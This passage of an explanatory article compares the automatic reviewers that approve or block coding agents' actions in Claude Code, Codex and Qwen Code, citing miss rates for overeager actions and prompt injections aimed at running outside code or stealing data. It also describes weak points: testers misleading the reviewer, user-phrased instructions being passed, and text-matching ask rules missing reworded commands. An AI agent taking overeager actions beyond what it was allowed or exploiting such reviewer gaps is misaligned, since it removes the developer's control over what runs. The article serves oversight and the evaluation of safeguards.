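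On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running outside code or stealing data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious. Their own testers also misled the reviewer, and they don't expect such a system to give guarantees.

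The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. It may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, since people approve most dangerous commands too.

Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, has a reviewer much like Claude Code's, with the same exemptions and two stages. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the first stage takes about 0.3 seconds and the full review 3 to 5 seconds. The reviewer runs on whichever fast model the developer has configured, so its quality varies between installations.

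Qwen Code is stricter with MCP tools. Unless a tool's author has opted in, the classifier receives the tool's name without its arguments. This keeps passwords and private text away from the classifier, but the classifier then can't tell which issue a `delete_issue` call would delete. It blocks most such calls. Developers who need such a tool write an allow rule, which makes its calls skip the classifier. For third-party tools, the reviewer therefore works much like an ordinary allowlist.

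| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the reviewer | Reads, most project edits, narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox and settings permit | Reads, workspace edits, narrow allow rules |
| Tool results in the reviewer's input | No | Yes | No |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Prompts once after 3 in a row |
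| Overeager actions missed | 17% (52 real cases) | 9.7% (synthetic cases) | No figure in its documentation |
| Harmless calls blocked | 0.4% of ordinary actions | At most about 0.9% of reviewed requests | No figure in its documentation |

The miss rates don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested different actions. Qwen Code's developers seem the most cautious about their own feature. Qwen Code's *Approval Mode* recommends the mode with ordinary prompts for most development work.

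### Transparency and responsibility

A developer who relies on a reviewer should be able to find out how it decides. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy with Codex's source code, and the reviewer gives a reason for each refusal. Claude Code can print its block rules, but in most sessions a refusal includes only the rule's name.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, notes that Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source, so outsiders can test it only inside Claude Code, on calls that the agent chooses to make. In the same study, auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction came from the user, which shows how much weight the classifier gives to the user's words. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran Claude Code with a different model as the classifier, so its results can't be used as error rates for Anthropic's own set-up.

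An automatic reviewer's most serious errors are the dangerous actions it allows, and these are also the hardest to find afterwards. Claude Code lists recent refusals for the developer to inspect, but a dangerous action that its classifier missed is among the thousands it allowed. Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, including approvals, which makes missed actions easier to find.

When an automatic reviewer approves an action, the developer is still responsible for it but may never have seen it. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Kunsman uses auto mode for routine work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to prompts before Claude comments on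 colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three keep some decisions for a person, though Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't typical.

Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Its own testers did badly, but a developer who gets one prompt a week, always about production, may read it properly, although nobody has measured this.

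In Claude Code, a developer can keep the prompt for a deployment command by writing an ask rule, which still applies in auto mode. The rule matches the command's text, so it can miss the same command written differently. Anthropic recommends that an administrator write a deny rule for actions that must never run, because a developer's own exceptions can override some of the classifier's rules.
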